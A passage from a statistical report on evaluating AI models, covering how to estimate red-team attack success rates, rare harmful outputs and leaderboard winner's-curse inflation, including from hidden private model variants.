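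Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a tester who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, by another tester or by one with no memory of the first campaign. If a model resists one such campaign of 50 attempts, the evaluator should use n = 1 when estimating how often campaigns succeed.

If the attempts come from families of similar attacks, the evaluator can divide the number of attempts, n, by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With five families of ten attempts and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 50 attempts carry about as much information as 26 independent ones.

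Published results often leave out the data needed for this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a single response is harmful.

### A predecessor broken in 12 of 400 attempts

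Suppose red-teamers broke the previous version of a model in 12 of 400 attempts. The evaluator sets m = 0.03 for the new version and, because versions differ, counts the old results as only k = 100. This prior is Beta(3, 97). The table shows what it does to two possible results for the new version, assuming independent attempts:

| New result | Raw rate | Shrunken rate | 95% upper bound without the prior | 95% upper bound with the prior |
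|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 5.3% | 19.9% | 8.6% |

If none of 50 attacks succeed, a success rate of 2 percent is more believable than zero. If 5 of 50 succeed, the raw rate is more than three times the predecessor's, but the shrunken rate is less than twice as high. The prior has removed two thirds of the apparent increase, and if the new version is easier to break, this adjustment hides much of the regression in safety.

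The prior does this because k = 100 assumes that rates change little between versions, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The probability that the true rate is 10 percent or more was 0.2 percent before the test and is only 1.5 percent after five successes in 50 attempts, compared with about 60 percent under a uniform prior. But the k = 100 prior also leads to a 92 percent posterior probability that the new version's rate is above 3 percent. An evaluator who publishes the shrunken rate should publish that probability too.

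A mixture prior, which weakens when old and new results disagree, helps less here than it did with exam scores. Giving 10 percent of the weight to a uniform prior raises the shrunken rate only from 5.3 to 5.8 percent. The uniform prior spreads probability over rates up to 100 percent, so it assigns 5 of 50 no more probability than the predecessor's prior does. The alternative prior has to describe plausible regressions. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10 percent, raises the shrunken rate to 6.4 percent.

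### What zero successes can prove

When no red-team attempts succeed, the standard 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is the rate p at which there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes. For 50 attempts, (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p is 5.8 percent. For n attempts, the bound is approximately 3/n.

With the predecessor's prior, the posterior is Beta(3, 147), and its 95th percentile is 4.2 percent. Without the prior, the testers would have needed 71 clean attempts to reach that bound. Using the prior is therefore equivalent to adding about 21 clean attempts that the testers never made on the new version, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the two versions are alike. If 5 of 50 attempts succeed, the prior puts the upper bound below the raw success rate.

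The bound of 5.8 percent assumes that the attempts were independent and correctly judged. If the 50 attempts came from the five families described above, a model that allows for the correlation gives about 8.3 percent. Judging errors can raise the bound even more. If the judge wrongly rejected two borderline successes, the result is 2 of 50 and the bound is 12.1 percent. For uncertain failure records, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) suggests doing the calculation for every possible count and using the least favourable answer.

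Detecting rare harms takes far more attempts. According to Kaur, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the harm rate. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass that test 59 percent of the time, and lowering that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence that the harm rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent (a likelihood ratio of about 14), but weak evidence that it is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent (a ratio of 1.3).

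Skilled red-teaming can provide more evidence per trial, as long as it distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85 percent of acceptable models, the same failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An evaluator therefore has to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it breaks acceptable ones.

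### When underestimating the risk costs more

The shrunken rate is the best single estimate if the evaluator wants the smallest expected squared error, which penalises errors in both directions equally. Suppose instead that each point of underestimation costs a and each point of overestimation costs b. Raising the reported rate slightly saves a for every point if the true rate is higher, and costs b for every point if it is lower. The evaluator should keep raising the reported rate r until the two balance:

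a × P(true rate > r) = b × P(true rate < r)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(true rate < r) = a/(a + b). The best figure is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of the posterior. With the predecessor's prior, it is:

| Cost of underestimation relative to overestimation | Quantile | After 0 of 50 | After 5 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th percentile | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 times | 75th percentile | 2.6% | 6.4% |
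| 9 times | 90th percentile | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| 19 times | 95th percentile | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Requiring the 95th percentile to be below the safety limit agrees with the earlier rule for approving a model when a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, because both require a probability below 5 percent that the model is unsafe. If the limit is a 5 percent attack success rate, a new version with 0 successful attacks in 50 attempts passes with the predecessor's prior and fails without it, so the evaluator would be approving it because of the old version's record.

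Reporting a high quantile penalizes a thinly tested model, but its developer can lower the figure by allowing more tests. The quantile rule also assumes that the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a different loss function in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. It can penalize underestimates more heavily, but the posterior mean is still the best figure to report because they designed the function to reward honest estimates.

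Unequal penalties affect which estimation method looks best. Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion on three small language models. With roughly equal penalties for overestimating and underestimating, their method beat the strongest rival on two models and nearly tied on the third. When the penalty for underestimating was much larger, the rival could win because it tended to overestimate.

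### Conservative priors

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and autonomous vehicles also have to draw conclusions from few or no failures. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior adds assumptions nobody has justified, and that when there are few failures, the conclusions depend heavily on those assumptions.

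Suppose an evaluator states only that they are 90 percent confident the new version's attack success rate is at most 3 percent. The worst prior consistent with this statement puts 90 percent of the probability on exactly 3 percent and the rest on one higher rate. After 50 attacks with no successes, the expected rate is 3.1 percent under this prior and 2.0 percent under Beta(3, 97). After 5,000 attacks with no successes, it is still 3.0 percent under the worst prior, but 0.06 percent under Beta(3, 97).

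Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain this floor in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The assessor never stated a belief that the rate might be well below 3 percent, so the method doesn't assume it. Their remedy is to also state beliefs about very low rates, including the chance that the system has no faults. That is reasonable for some simple protection software but hard to defend for a language model.

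They also found that using an old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900). After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, that prior gives an expected failure rate of 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 in a million.

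Clean tests rule out high failure rates, which removes the upper tail of the old distribution and lowers the average. But the new system might be better in exactly the cases where the old one was bad, and still have a moderate failure rate that the tests can't rule out. This possibility hardly matters when there are few tests. In the 12-of-400 example, the same worst-case calculation gives a failure rate of about 2 percent after 50 clean attempts.

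Adding more evidence from an old setting helps only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. With 1,000 failure-free scenarios added from the old setting, confidence that the vehicle is safe enough rises from 0.844 to 0.899 and levels off there.

Supporting a reliability claim can take far more clean tests under a conservative prior than under a uniform one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 clean tests. Three conservative priors, each matching the uniform one on only a few probabilities, require between about 39,000 and 47,000. If the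 assessor has stated too few beliefs, no number of clean tests can support the claim after a single failure. For red-teaming, the conservative method is probably most useful for checking how much of a reassuring result comes from the prior.

### When one success is enough

If an attacker needs only one harmful answer, further successes may add little to the harm, so the evaluator should estimate the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker is likely to make. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the new version's shrunken rate is 2 percent. But allowing for uncertainty about the true rate, an attacker would have a 58 percent chance of at least one success in 50 more independent attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 200.

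That calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but in practice some are much more likely to succeed than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these chances with a Beta distribution and estimate its parameters, α and β, from each request's number of successes. When N is large, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

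Suppose model A's success rates follow Beta(0.1, 3.23), with a mean of 3 percent, and model B's follow Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2 percent. Most of A's weakness is in a few requests, while B's is spread over many:

| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed at least once, model A | Requests that succeed at least once, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 30% | 67% |
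| 1,000 | 44% | 95% |

Model B looks safer with one attempt per request but is much less safe with a hundred. Shrinking the two mean rates couldn't reveal this. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was weaker on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The prediction applies only to the same kind of requests, attack and judge.

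Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give harmful answers when requests are simply repeated, without any special attack. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. It was safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe beyond about 1,000.

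The automated judge may have flagged some of those answers by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. The figures are therefore reliable only if the judge's false alarm rate is extremely low, which is much harder to check than its ordinary accuracy.

### Estimating very rare behaviour

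A model with many users effectively faces a very large number of attempts. Angell and colleagues note that if a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce one a day on average. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that developers never saw in testing to become prominent in use. We can't learn anything useful about probabilities this small from fifty attempts without a harmful answer.

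Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a copy of the model they altered to be less safe. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered copy. If an answer is 50 times as likely from the altered copy, it counts as one fiftieth of a harmful answer. This method, called importance sampling, used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates. It could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. It may still miss harmful answers that the altered copy rarely gives.

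*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method uses signals from inside the model to identify unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful, and regularly shifts sampling effort toward them. In experiments on safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

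An evaluator can shrink these estimates by giving each raw estimate the weight V/(V + σ²) used earlier, with the method's own sampling variance as σ². The evaluator shouldn't enter them as s successes in n results, because weighted samples don't have the sampling variance of independent attempts. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers has to rely on ordinary sampling.

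## Does shrinkage remove the luck from a winning score?

Leaderboards draw attention to the highest score, which probably overstates the model's true score even if every test was fair. A model usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. The resulting overstatement is known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1971 paper on auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

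In one simulation, two models with true scores of 0.500 and 0.505 each attempted 500 tasks. The winning score averaged 0.515, but the winner's true score averaged only 0.503, and the worse model won 43 percent of the time. When the true scores were 0.10 apart, the gap between the winning score and the winner's true score almost vanished, because the better model nearly always won regardless of luck.

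Shrinkage can remove this inflation, but only if the prior describes the pool of candidates that the winner came from.

### Why the winner needs no extra correction

Suppose ten models have true scores with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 5 points, so the right prior strength is k = 83. All ten get the same number of results. If true scores and luck follow bell curves, the top-ranked model has these averages:

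| Results per model | Raw score | True score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.825 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 200 | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 500 | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

The winner's raw score is 7.8 points too high with 50 results and 1.2 too high with 500. The shrunken score is right on average in every row, although the formula doesn't depend on which model won. Because every model has the same number of results, shrinkage corrects the winning score without changing the winner.

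The statistician Philip Dawid explained why in 1994: "Bayesian posterior distributions are already fully conditioned on the data" (quoted in Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, 2008). An evaluator who has all ten scores can already see which is highest, so learning that a model won adds no information.

If the prior is known, the evaluator doesn't need the other nine scores to estimate the winner's true score. Suppose the winner's raw score is 0.80. It won because the other nine models scored lower, and the chance of that depends on their true scores and their luck. If the models' true scores are independent draws from the prior, that chance is the same whatever the winner's true score is, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

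This means that, with k = 83, a model with 400 successes in 500 gets a shrunken score of 0.786 whether it beat one rival or 199. On average, the best of 200 models owes more to luck than the better of two. Shrinkage allows for that because the best of 200 usually has a higher raw score, and the formula takes more off scores that are further from the mean. With 500 results per model, it lowers the winning score by an average of 0.4 points when there are two models and 2.1 points when there are 200.

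Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents a version of this correction that doesn't assume a shape for the prior. Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. If luck follows a bell curve with standard error σ, and f(x) is the height at x of the curve that describes the whole group's raw scores, then the expected true score of a model with raw score x is

x + σ² × (slope of log f at x)

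Near the top of a leaderboard, f usually slopes downward, because lower scores are more common than higher ones. A high score is therefore more likely to come from a slightly worse model with good luck than from a slightly better one with bad luck, so the formula lowers it. A steeper slope means a larger correction. If the true scores also follow a bell curve, the formula gives the raw score a weight of V/(V + σ²). The evaluator has to estimate f from the scores, which requires many models, and the estimate is least reliable at the extremes, where the winning score is.

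### When a posterior mean is still too high

A Bayesian method can leave nearly all of the luck in a winning score if the prior is weak. For example, a uniform prior (m = 0.5, k = 2) shrinks the score for 400 successes in 500 only from 0.800 to 0.799. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports that Dawid blamed such failures on a poor choice of prior, not on Bayesian updating.

The guarantee also holds on average over many groups of models drawn from the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that a posterior needs no adjustment for selection if both the true values and the data are random. It does need one if the true values are fixed and only the data vary. For example, if the top five models on a leaderboard have the same true value, whichever scores highest will be lucky every time someone repeats the test. A prior that treats close ties as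 unlikely won't remove all of that luck.

Some statisticians reject Dawid's conclusion more generally. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, considers data that an analyst sees only if the data meet some condition, and proposes using a posterior that accounts for the condition. According to *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), Harville also shows that this is equivalent to using a different prior. In practice, then, the disagreement is largely about which prior describes the cases the analyst sees.

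### Estimating the luck by resampling

Xu and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no prior. They estimate the winner's luck with a bootstrap. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each.
2. Rank the models on this smaller test, and note how far the winner's score exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
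3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because scores from 500 tasks are less noisy than scores from 268.

The result estimates how much the top position inflates a score, and the same calculation works for every other position. When the leading models are nearly tied, it is important to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has. The observed gaps between these models are partly luck, but a bootstrap treats the gaps as real. In a resample of all 500 tasks, the observed leader therefore comes first too often, and the estimated inflation is too small. A smaller resample adds more noise, which makes the gaps matter less.

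They applied this correction to 14 benchmarks, which lowered the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. The largest correction was on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50 tasks and 81 models, where the top score fell from 86.8 to 82.9 percent. The smallest was on WildBench, which has 988 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 models, two tied for first place at 79.2 percent, and the correction lowered both to 78.3 percent. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point reduction.

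To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored the winner again on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. Both figures come from half-length tests, where inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark. The error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.8 to 3.2 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test.

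### Why empirical Bayes did worse in their test

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with empirical Bayes, using the same Beta prior and formula as this report's examples. They simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, so they knew every model's true score:

| Correction | Average inflation left in the winning score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
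| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Bootstrap with all tasks | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated splitting of the tasks | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Empirical Bayes removed only 22 percent of the inflation, compared with 85 percent for the smaller bootstrap, probably because it estimated one prior from all 173 models. Their scores differ so much that the prior is very weak and can't reflect how close the leading models' scores are. It lowered the winning score by only 0.32 points on average, which corresponds to a k of about 5 if the score was 0.79 and the group average 0.50.

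A narrower group would help. Suppose the models released in the past six months have a mean of 0.74 and a spread of 3 points, which gives k = 213. If the models' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the right strength for shrinking gaps between models is half of that. A score of 0.792 on 500 tasks then becomes 0.783. These values are invented, but they show that empirical Bayes can make a correction of the size Xu and colleagues found. The evaluator should choose the group by release date or another criterion that doesn't depend on luck. Choosing the models with the highest raw scores would favor lucky ones and make the group's average too high.

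Empirical Bayes treats the models as draws from a distribution with a particular shape, and needs only each model's s and n. The bootstrap instead treats the models as fixed and the tasks as independent draws from a larger population. It allows any correlation between models, but it needs every model's result on every task. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, Xu and colleagues could use only the 395 tasks for which they had results from every model. Shrinkage is better suited to comparing a model that has 20 results with others that have 500, because an evaluator would have to discard most of the data to use the bootstrap.

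The bootstrap can also correct too much. In the two-model simulation with a gap of 10 points, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. The size of the resample matters too. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation of the top position ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 points, depending on how many tasks they drew. (The published correction of 0.9 is an average over the two positions that the tied leaders share.)

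### Is the winner the best model?

A corrected score can be accurate even if another model is better. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two errors that people often confuse: the gap between the winning score and the winner's own true score, and the gap between the winning score and the best option's true score. The first minus the second equals the regret from choosing the winner.

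In the example with ten models and 500 results each, the winning raw score averages 0.783, the winner's true score 0.771 and the best model's true score 0.777. The winning score is therefore 1.2 points above the winner's true score and 0.6 points above the best model's. Regret, the gap between the two true scores, is also 0.6 points. Shrinkage removes the 1.2 points but doesn't reduce the regret, because the same model still wins. In a study of experiments that compare treatments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the highest raw average did best at limiting regret, and that no correction was best for every purpose.

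The top-ranked model is often not the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. The reported winner was the best model in 0 to 58 percent of resamplings, depending on the test. The paper proposes publishing a set of models that has at least a 95 percent chance of including the best one. These sets contained between 8 and 35 models. But when the leading models are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

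Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Verified. In their resamples, the two tied leaders each came first about 30 percent of the time and the third-placed model 26 percent of the time. They calculated the range of places that covered 80 percent of each model's resamples, and put 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier because these models' ranges all shared at least one place. But the size of the tier depends on the method. It grows to 29 models if the ranges have to cover 99 percent of resamples, and falls to 4 if results on problems from the same software project are treated as correlated.

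### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

All these corrections assume that the evaluator can see the candidates or knows what pool they came from. A developer can get around them by testing many variants in private and publishing only the best result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, found that this was happening on Arena. They collected battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate ranking for image tasks is included. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

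The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is about what one would expect from chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains several places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that difference may be real.

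Arena replied that every developer could test several variants, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the variants' scores in a simulation where testing more variants raised the best score by 50 points or more. Arena calculated that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage fades as new votes come in.

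The 11-point figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high on average. But 11 points isn't small when the top ten can fit within 15, as it did in September 2026. New votes also remove the advantage slowly. If the 3,000 private votes still count toward the score, 2,000 new ones reduce it only from 11 points to about 7.

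If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to label its model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's later "preliminary" label doesn't depend on how many variants the developer tested. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every private score and limiting how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 included neither measure. Developers could still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test was complete.

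### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, all with a true score of 0.70, on 500 independent results each. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points, and the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The highest raw score is therefore about 0.741 on average, which is 4.1 points too high.

Shrinkage removes little of the luck. With m = 0.70 and the k of 105 estimated earlier from eight models, the published variant's shrunken score is 0.734, still 3.4 points too high. That prior describes how much different models vary, and a spread of 4 or 5 points between models makes a true score of 0.74 quite believable. The variants all have the same true score, so the right prior for comparing them is infinitely strong.

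Dawid's argument fails here because the variants' true scores aren't independent. If the common true score is 0.70, the other 26 variants all score below 0.741 about 55 percent of the time. If it is 0.74, this almost never happens. Winning is therefore evidence about the true score, but the evaluator can't use it without knowing that the other 26 variants exist. Yekutieli describes the same distinction in work by Mandel and Rinott on success rates. Selection affects the Bayesian answer if all the experiments share one rate, but not if each has its own randomly drawn rate.

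Hidden variants can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a competitor submits a single model with a true score of 0.72 and 500 results. The highest-scoring of the 27 variants will rank above it about four times out of five, even though every variant has a lower true score. Shrinking both scores toward the same mean with the same k can't reverse the order.

If the developer published all 27 scores, the evaluator could shrink the best one toward the variants' own average. Even if their true scores had a spread of 1 point, the right k would be about 2,100, so the winner would keep only 19 percent of its lead over that average. If the evaluator doesn't have the other scores, the simplest remedy is to test the published variant again. Its expected score on 500 new items would be 0.70. Combining the old and new results would still inflate the score by about 2 points, so the evaluator should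 use only the new ones.

### How much hidden variants matter

The figure of 4.1 points is probably too high for real variants scored on the same test, because much of their luck is shared, and shared luck gives no variant an advantage. If the variants are equally good and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times that figure.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five variants of a small Qwen model. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but only 0.46 for the variants' overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and the mathematics test GSM8K with 1,319. Most of the luck in it came from the shorter test, where the variants were less alike. On a 500-item test, these correlations would give the following average inflation,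 in points:

| Number of equally good variants | Independent | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The right correlation also depends on what an evaluator means by a new test. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions, the correlation between overall scores rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

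Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how correlated they are, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could be with a published lead still significant. For a single model, a lead is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. If the model is the best of 27 variants, the standard correction, which is valid for any correlation, raises this threshold to 2.90. Under the correlations they consider, the threshold for 27 variants is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, the same as for 5 to 19 independent variants.

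They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be significant even without any hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours are bound to be close on a leaderboard with nearly 400 models, and these results don't mean that models far apart in the ranking are equally good.

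Hidden variants therefore affected the conclusion for only a few claims. The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants under most of the correlations Yang and Chen considered, but not with 27. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would no longer be significant with three. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors would remain significant with 27 variants, whatever their correlation.

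These calculations assume that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. A developer who uses each result to design the next variant may gradually fit the models to the test, and then even a large lead may disappear on new items.
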